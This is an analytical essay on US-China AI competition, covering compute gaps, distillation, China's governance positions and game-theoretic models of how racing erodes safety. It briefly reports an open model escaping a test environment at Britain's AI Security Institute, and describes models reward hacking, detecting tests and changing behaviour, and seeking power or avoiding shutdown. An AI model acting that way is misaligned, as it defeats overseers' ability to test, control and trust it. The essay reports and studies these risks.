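The American advantage in compute should have produced a bigger lead than it has. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese labs make up half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. They can also copy methods that others have already shown to work, and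 buy training data for less a few months after the leaders do. So China would probably build AI more slowly if the United States slowed down.

Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and less distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. On the Institute for Progress's numbers, 12 months is plausible if distillation nearly stopped, but 24 months looks much harder. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months, so a 24-month lead would take more than 150 times China's compute. Anthropic expects the leader's advantage to compound as AI does more of the research, which would reduce the compute needed, though it is hard to know by how much.

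Distillation will also be hard to stop. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence suggests that this and other defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find workarounds. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. NDTV points out that a tougher American policy could lead Beijing to restrict rare earths again. Trump has also been open to selling China some advanced Nvidia chips, and how much export controls help is disputed.

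### Whether the leader would slow down

In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that on safety. The lead turned out to be well under half as long, but even seven to nine months might leave room for some delay. If American labs kept building at the same speed but released each model six months later, after more testing, Chinese labs would have to learn from models that were six months older, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute would shorten the lead more, though less than one might expect. A lab that gave up half its compute would lose an estimated three months of its lead. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own labs without an agreement with China and still stay ahead.

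Delaying releases, however, would not slow down work inside the labs, where recursive self-improvement takes place. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That is longer than the entire current lead, so the United States could gain that much time only if its lead grew or China slowed down as well. Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

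A two-year lead over China would not end the competition among American companies such as OpenAI and Google. Karpf (2026) questions in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his essay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company that tries to lead for the sake of safety draws others into the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field but says Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for its mission.

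Since September, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX have responded favourably to Amodei's plan, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators can report that a company is cutting corners, but reporting alone does not slow anything down. They may also depend on the company they are checking. Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

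President Trump is a bigger obstacle. He called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. If "whoever wins AI wins", as he puts it, every month spent on safety risks losing everything. The more power people expect a lead to bring, the harder it will be to persuade a president to give up any of that lead. Another incident might change that, since the Hugging Face break-in helped change Amodei's mind.

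Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told WYSO that Beijing sees this differently. If the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

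## China's case: sovereignty, open models and UN-led rules

China's government argues that AI should not belong to one country or a handful of companies. It objects that American chip controls hold back other countries' development, encourages developers to share their models, and wants the United Nations to lead in setting rules. On 17 July 2026, the day after 29 states founded WAICO, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*).

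### The right to choose a supplier

That same month, Chinese diplomats presented a doctrine of "digital sovereignty" at a new UN forum on information technology and international security. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says every country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, and adds, "No country should be forced to take sides." It also opposes technological monopolies and "over-securitization", or treating ordinary trade as a security threat.

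The ministry's announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents digital sovereignty as the next step after "cyber sovereignty", the older Chinese principle that each government may run the internet on its territory as it sees fit. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces digital sovereignty to October 2023, when China asked countries that supply AI abroad to respect their customers' sovereignty. The idea became more useful to Beijing in August 2026, when a leak revealed the American draft letter telling countries to pick a side.

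Beijing's argument against chip controls is mainly economic. If AI raises productivity in farming, medicine and manufacturing, a country that cannot buy good chips falls behind in all three. A control that Washington calls a security measure then limits how rich that country can become. Xi warned of "new historical injustice in AI", presumably because countries that missed earlier industrial revolutions could miss this one too. Replying to sanctions in September 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" (*MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*). A year later, the ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "computing power monopoly" and defended distillation as normal industry practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

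This argument is strongest for countries such as India, which is not a rival of the United States but faced limits on American chips under the AI Diffusion Rule. It is weaker for China, because the same chips can train a hospital's model or help an army choose targets, so the controls can deny development and protect security at the same time. China has also banned or restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which fits poorly with the ministry's call for supply chains to stay "open, secure and stable".

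### Rules made at the United Nations

The Chinese government's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls the UN the "main channel" for closing the digital divide and supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. The position paper adds that "small-circle governance" should not replace international governance, and that companies should not take over the role of states. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun repeated the point in September 2026, after American AI executives called for a slower pace, saying "No single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own," according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

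The principle behind UN-led rules is fair, because most countries have no frontier lab or G7 seat but do have a vote in the UN General Assembly. China has also proposed some practical work, including global standards for testing how risky a large model is and arrangements for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments.

The UN also suits China because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, its resolutions are not binding, and the UN has no inspectors who could enter an AI lab. A slow search for consensus would leave Chinese developers free to catch up, though it wouldn't restrict American developers either. China is also willing to deal with Washington directly. Guo called the new US-China dialogue an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, but still asked for the UN to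 have the central role.

China founded WAICO outside the UN, which fits awkwardly with its call for UN-led rules. Xi described it as an answer to "the call of the Global South". In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says she thinks WAICO is a bid to compete with Washington over global rules and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She expects it to appeal to governments that cannot afford American frontier models and are tired of following rules they did not help write. But China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations have had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join.

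Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, in addition to Chinese aid and loans. That is about 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten per country. He also offered centres for applying AI, run with six regional and international groupings such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. These offers are useful, but they cost little compared with a data centre.

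### Open models abroad, self-reliance at home

Open-weight models are China's most valuable offering. On the day of the WAICO signing, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), an essay that makes the Chinese case for open weights, reports that Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models tested by the firm Artificial Analysis. Zhou stresses that companies and universities can run such a model themselves without paying a licence fee, and that using one through its developer's service costs far less than using a comparable closed American model, sometimes less than a tenth as much.

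The next day the Chinese government issued an action plan covering eight areas of cooperation. According to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), these include better access to computing power and data, and international open-source communities that countries would build together.

This openness has limits. The 2025 action plan promotes the free flow of only "non-sensitive" technology, and China decides what counts as sensitive. A model that is free to download can also be expensive to run. Even heavily compressed, Kimi K3's parameters would fill more than a terabyte of memory, so a ministry that wants to use the model needs a server full of costly AI chips or a cloud company that has one.

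China's new five-year plan gives priority to self-reliance in chips, computing power and robotics, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). This policy and China's support for open models help each other. If China makes its own chips, Washington cannot switch off the AI that China uses or the services it sells abroad. Open models let Chinese developers win foreign users who find their own hardware, which saves scarce chips for training.

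Foreign users who build on Chinese models learn Chinese methods and may later prefer Chinese cloud services and technical standards. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on the profits that pay for American research. The more countries rely on Chinese AI, the harder it is for the United States to isolate China.

The resulting sovereignty is uneven, because China intends to make as much of the AI stack as it can, while most of its partners would only gain a second supplier.

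### How China's government sees the risks

Since 2024, Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control. In the 2025 edition of its safety framework, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, described AI making sudden leaps in intelligence, copying itself and "competing with humanity for control", as quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In the 2026 edition, published on 14 September, the regulator added that AI is increasingly capable of deception.

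China has since introduced rules for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Since May 2026, developers have had to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China is also preparing a compulsory national safety standard for agents.

Xi's July speech was his first known warning about "loss of control" over AI in particular. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina that "control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology. It is therefore unclear whether Xi shares the worry that an AI system might pursue goals of its own. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group links the change of tone to China's progress in AI. Lu says safety seemed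 a distant problem to Chinese officials while their models lagged, but matters more now that those models are close to the frontier.

In September, China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours, steal secrets and threaten the country's "political security", according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*. His list of six threats, reported in World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, includes American trade blacklists and closed-source models as well as cyberattacks and military AI. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, sees this as a sign that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest with adversaries and will not sacrifice political security for an international agreement.

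On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's own view, and it does not call for a slowdown.

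Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the state security ministry, made a more practical proposal in September, calling on governments to agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response instead of a fixed red line. More than 200 researchers and former heads of state had asked the UN in 2025 for binding red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or that nobody may build. But governments must agree where to draw a red line before they know which abilities will prove dangerous. With response levels, a minor incident could lead to a phone call and a serious one to joint action.

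Shared terms are a sensible place to start, because even the phrase in *Qiushi* that jacquesthibs translates as "intelligence explosion" can be read as the milder "intelligence burst". But response levels would mostly apply after something had gone wrong, and would not by themselves stop anyone from building a dangerous system. This makes the proposal easier for Beijing to accept but less useful against an accident that leaves no time to respond.

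### Why Beijing will not endorse a slowdown

Guo dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily compared the American companies' proposed coordination to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list.

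These reactions are partly propaganda, but Amodei had given Beijing reason to be suspicious. In the same essay, he asked for China's cooperation on pacing and proposed withholding chips to widen the American lead. A slowdown now would also leave the United States ahead. Mint reports that the people building and regulating China's leading models want to catch up first, and that some of their engineers regard an AI apocalypse as a "first-world problem".

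China can slow down when it wants to, as it did in 2023, when its developers held back chatbots for months while regulators finished their rules on generative AI. That only delayed product releases, though, and Amodei is asking for limits on how fast labs build more capable systems.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's published policy focuses on using AI across the economy. The action plan calls for using it in manufacturing, health care, education and farming, and Xi spoke of upgrading old industries and building new ones. The government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 90% penetration across the economy by 2030, up from its target of 70% for 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026). Much of the American case for a crash programme assumes that China is running one or soon will be, but Xi's speech, the action plan and the position paper do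 not mention superintelligence or AGI. JPMorganChase concludes that the United States is betting on the most capable models and China on wide adoption, cheap models and exports.

Spending fits that reading. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and calls the American advantage in capital overwhelming. China's state support for chips and AI is in the tens of billions. That figure excludes private money, so the two are not directly comparable, but the state support does not look like a crash programme to overtake the United States.

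Chinese laboratories have more ambitious goals than those in the policy documents. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in November 2025 that the success of the AI revolution could be measured by whether it replaces the vast majority of jobs, though he also warned that this would shake society. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but have not yet thought much about systems far beyond it. But a lab that gets AI to improve itself could end up with superintelligence even if it did not set out to build it.

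The Chinese government also cares about frontier AI. A 2017 plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chen Yixin called AI the main battleground of global technological competition.

China's shortage of compute makes its aims hard to interpret. Chinese labs have so much less compute than the top American labs that China could not lead a race to superintelligence today even if its leaders wanted one. A government with too few chips would sensibly put AI to work in factories whatever its long-term hopes. The policy documents are therefore better evidence of what China is doing than of what it would do with more chips. How Chinese companies used a large new supply would be more telling. If they put most of it into a few enormous training runs, the case that China mainly wants deployment would look much weaker.

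As of the start of December 2026, the evidence suggests that the Chinese government mainly aims to deploy AI, while Chinese labs are trying to stay close to the American frontier and some are pursuing AGI. There is no good public evidence of a state project to build superintelligence first. Such a project could be secret, but it would need a great many chips, which are China's main shortage.

### Censorship, dependence and closing the door

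China's chatbots must echo the Communist Party's positions, and critics doubt that a government with such rules will protect anyone else's freedom to choose. Puel argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. The Chinese reply is that AI trained on American values is not neutral either. In the Henan government's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026), a Chinese scholar says AI should respect cultural diversity "rather than enforcing a singular ideological template".

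Digital sovereignty gives the choice to states, so it is a reasonable answer to a government that dislikes American chatbots but doesn't help citizens who object to their own government's censorship. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would apply the principle evenly. Taiwan is building a language model on its own data and minority languages, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

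Schaefer worries about dependence, calling the popularity of China's open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make the world rely on Chinese technology. The Foreign Ministry rejects the related charge that China holds poorer countries back. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, Mao said China "never pulls up the ladder", citing the affordable equipment and expertise it supplies. A better reply to the worry about dependence is that nobody in Beijing can switch off a model that runs on someone else's servers, and its users can inspect it and retrain it to drop the Party's line. The risk of dependence is greater with Chinese chips, cloud services and maintenance contracts, where the supplier keeps control.

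Researchers said in August that Kimi K3, an open model, had escaped from an isolated test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A developer can withdraw a closed model that proves unsafe, but it cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. That is hard to reconcile with Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control.

That may be one reason why China could start to restrict access to its open models. Arcesati cites media reports that Beijing may do so, and says it is unclear whether officials fear dangerous AI or the loss of Chinese know-how. Schaefer adds a commercial reason: bigger models cost more to train, and companies need to earn that money back. Xi's July speech suggests that China is not ready to give up open source yet. If it did, countries that rely on Chinese models would keep the versions they had, but those would soon fall behind,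 and newer ones would be available only on Beijing's terms.

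## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Supporters of an American lead want protection from what a rival might do with very powerful AI, but their critics argue that racing to build it would put every country in more danger, including the winner. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues set out three risks: a country could lose the race, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but no earlier weapon could have escaped and pursued goals of its own.

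### Losing the race or starting a war

At most one country can win an AI race, and it may not be the one that started it. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could create the competitor that Americans fear.

A race would also bring AI into armed forces sooner and leave commanders less time to think in a crisis. If one side's AI can choose targets in minutes, a rival that waits for human approval may fear losing its weapons before it can fire them. The rival would then be tempted to let AI make more decisions, possibly including the launch of nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that they will not do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would hold to that, especially a weaker one that was falling behind. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

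AI also makes it harder to tell which side is stronger. Governments can count missiles and bombers by satellite, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how much military strength a model adds. One side may have secretly hacked the other's systems before a crisis begins. Both governments could then go to war thinking they had a good chance of winning.

Fear of a shift in power could be an even stronger motive. A government that expects a rival to dominate it in two years, but thinks it could still hold its own today, has a reason to attack before the balance changes. Data centres and chip factories would be natural targets. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more dangerous. Some strategists want to use the fear of a power shift to prevent a race, by threatening to sabotage any bid for dominance.

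Rendall and colleagues themselves have doubts about preventive war. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The argument rests on comparisons with older weapons, so it gives reason for concern but doesn't show how likely such a war is.

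### Losing control of the AI

The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for good results, and capable models often get the reward in ways nobody intended. Developers can also see what a model does much more easily than why, and different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour afterwards. Testing helps less than it used to, because frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

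A misaligned AI could harm people without hating them, because gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve almost any goal. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that AI would seek power by 2043.

Racing leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that safety researchers need current AI systems, both as tools and as things to study. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation before newer systems replace it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to cut those tests short.

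A race would also promote secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Even careful developers may disagree about what is safe, and if several could each build a system, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the "unilateralist's curse". If five labs each had a one in ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of them built it.

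### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions used to justify a crash programme: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

If superintelligence would let the United States overpower China, China has to treat an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. China could try to steal the research, as Soviet spies did with the Manhattan Project, or it could attack. Better security might therefore make an attack more likely, because China would have more reason to use force if it couldn't catch up by stealing.

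Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three cases. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. China might not notice the project, which is unlikely given the data centres, energy and researchers it would need. Or China might think it could still win, in which case the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

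If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, people are also more likely to lose control of it. Rivals could keep up if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability. Such a jump would leave the least time for methods of control to catch up. Even if people kept control, a system that could defeat any foreign army could help the few in charge of it seize power at home, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

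This is a strong argument against a crash programme but a weaker one against chip controls or faster adoption of AI. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But they expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI. That looks less certain in 2026, because the companies that sell chatbots to offices are also trying to automate AI research, often with the same chips.

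They describe the choice facing the two powers as a trust dilemma, which differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their example gives a state these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

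| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. Restraint could therefore make sense even if trust and any system for checking compliance were far from perfect. But the numbers are only illustrative, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do so too.

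### Why a leader cuts safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition reduces caution. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

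A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It compares two expected payoffs:

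- If it overtakes, it gets about *s* − Δ, its chance of avoiding a disaster.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to the second team.

The second team gains by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose any safety level up to Δ/*e*, capped at 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

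With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes the leader or not. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with safety just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win, so it would choose to overtake.

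The leader in this model cuts safety because a less careful rival could overtake a cautious leader. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. Widening the gap to 0.5 would allow complete safety, which supports the argument for a comfortable lead. Halving enmity to 0.25, with the gap still at 0.2, would raise safety to 0.8. But measures that widen the gap may also increase enmity. If chip controls widened the gap to 0.3 but raised enmity to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4.

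Knowing more about capabilities can also be dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. Without that knowledge, teams can't tell when cutting a corner would win them the race. It would be hard to keep real labs that ignorant, and secrecy would make an agreement harder to reach.

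### Dangerous laggards and risky safety research

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that gain knowledge over time and decide when to deploy a risky technology. When rivals can wait and learn in this way, narrowing the gap between them can raise or lower the risk they share. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not cut corners, and the risk rises if it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, cutting corners may be its only good chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the risk because the laggard no longer needs to cut corners.

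China's labs are only several months behind, which could put them in that dangerous position if the two countries became hostile enough. Trying to keep a capable rival just behind might then be riskier than having a larger lead or being tied.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. A game with volunteers cannot show how governments would behave, but it suggests that the effect is not confined to mathematical models.

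Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can raise the overall risk if it makes a dangerous technology just safe enough for a state to deploy. Suppose a state can deploy a weak version of a technology with a 2% chance of disaster, or a powerful one with a 20% chance. It decides that 20% is too much and deploys the weak version. Researchers then halve the danger of the powerful version, and the state decides that 10% is worth it. The state now faces five times the risk it faced before. If researchers instead cut the danger to 1%, the state would end up safer than it started.

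*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of competing companies to compare doing more safety work with slowing down. It follows three labs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk to 54%. Holding every lab to the same limit on the share used to make AI more capable stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4%. These figures are not forecasts, since the 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, but they show that a race can remain dangerous even when every lab devotes much more computing power to safety.

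### How fear of catastrophe changes the game

A race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending partly on how bad the players think a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model of two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause until it is safe. In the model, there is a 15% chance of losing control of the AI if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state wins.

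Take two equally capable states in a contest where the winner gains everything. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. At *C* = 0 a catastrophe is no worse than losing to the rival, while at *C* = 3 it is three times as bad as winning is good. Racing against a state that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50% to 68%, if the model's setting for technological uncertainty is 0.2. The formulas then give a state these payoffs:

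| State's choice | Rival's choice | *C* = 0 | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Pause | Race | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Race | Race | 0.43 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

At *C* = 0 the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, but if both race, each gets 0.43, compared with 0.50 if both pause. At *C* = 1 they are in a trust dilemma, because each does slightly better by pausing if its rival pauses, but better by racing if its rival races. At *C* = 3 each does better by pausing whatever its rival does, so restraint is stable even without trust. The type of game changes at about *C* = 0.76 and *C* = 2.2.

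Restraint is also easier when winning brings less advantage over losing. If the losing state still got 30% of the value of winning, perhaps because the winner shared medicines and other benefits, the first threshold would fall from 0.76 to 0.23 and the second from 2.2 to 1.2. A believable promise to share the gains from AI could therefore help prevent a race, even if nobody's view of the danger changed.

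Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about catastrophe. As evidence, they cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the Biden administration's order on AI safety that year. Much of this evidence is old, and we can infer little from it about the present American government. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

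### Replies to the case against racing

A rival may not share the fear of catastrophe. In the table, a state that sets *C* at 3 pauses whatever happens, while a rival that sets it at 0 races. The worried state then expects a payoff of 0.02 and its rival expects 0.58. Convincing only Washington or only Beijing of the danger would therefore not be enough to make both pause. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states put the same cost on a catastrophe, and leave differing beliefs to later work.

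Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race even though it fears losing control of superintelligence. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would build it despite the risk of human extinction. An agreement could change that decision by lowering the 20%, but only if American leaders believed China would keep to it.

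A second objection is that the models assume much of what they need to prove. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions slow a team down and that whoever finishes first decides the outcome, so their teams unsurprisingly cut corners. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all risk, which would be true only if researchers used the time to solve the alignment problem. Their pause is also temporary, since one of the states still wins in the end. Rendall and colleagues accept that better algorithms would probably let others build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

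These are fair criticisms, but the case for racing also depends on unproven assumptions, such as a decisive advantage for the winner. The models are useful for working out what someone must believe to favour a policy, though they do not show that a catastrophe is likely. A person who thinks losing control of AI would be no worse than a Chinese victory has reason to race, while one who thinks it would be several times worse has reason to stop.

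The most politically powerful objection to restraint is that it would give the lead to the less careful side. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

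The same thing can happen in their model. If one state has a capability lead of 0.2 and *C* is 1, the leader is far enough ahead to prefer safety, so it pauses, but the laggard sees an opening and races. The leader's chance of winning falls from 73% to 56%, and the laggard's rises from 27% to 44%. Gan finds a similar problem among companies. If one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to all of them.

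This is a good reason not to rely on one side's restraint, but most opponents of racing want both sides to hold back. A country can also do some useful things alone. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states should share any solutions to the alignment problem, since none of them gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would make the laggard safer without slowing the leader, though it could backfire if it made a reckless deployment look acceptable.

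### Who wants to avoid a race

Much of the detailed argument comes from a small group of academics. Leonard Dung co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and also worked on the papers by Rendall and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues, so the three papers are not independent of one another. The moratorium paper has two authors from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

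Many more people want to avoid a race. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. AI industry employees also expressed support for avoiding a race in a July 2026 letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

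Supporters of this argument propose different policies. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban, while Rendall and colleagues think it may be more feasible to steer AI towards forms that favour defence, and would start by bringing Chinese experts into existing international safety forums. Amodei also fears losing control of AI, but he wants a larger American lead, which opponents of racing see as part of the problem.

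## The case that there is no single race

Some analysts think that the United States and China are competing over several things at once in AI, that the competition has no finish line, and that the largest gains go to countries that put AI to wide use. They disagree with both the people who want to win an AI race and the people who fear one, who mostly see a single contest with a single winner. If the analysts are right, being a few months ahead is worth less than either group supposes, and there is less reason to take risks to get there.

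### Several contests with different leaders

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, divides the competition into four parts in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). The United States and China compete over the most capable models, the chips and data centres behind them, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in physical things such as robots, factories and vehicles. American firms lead in models and computing, while Chinese firms could do better in the other two areas by selling AI that is slightly less advanced but cheaper. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security agencies and another to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption.

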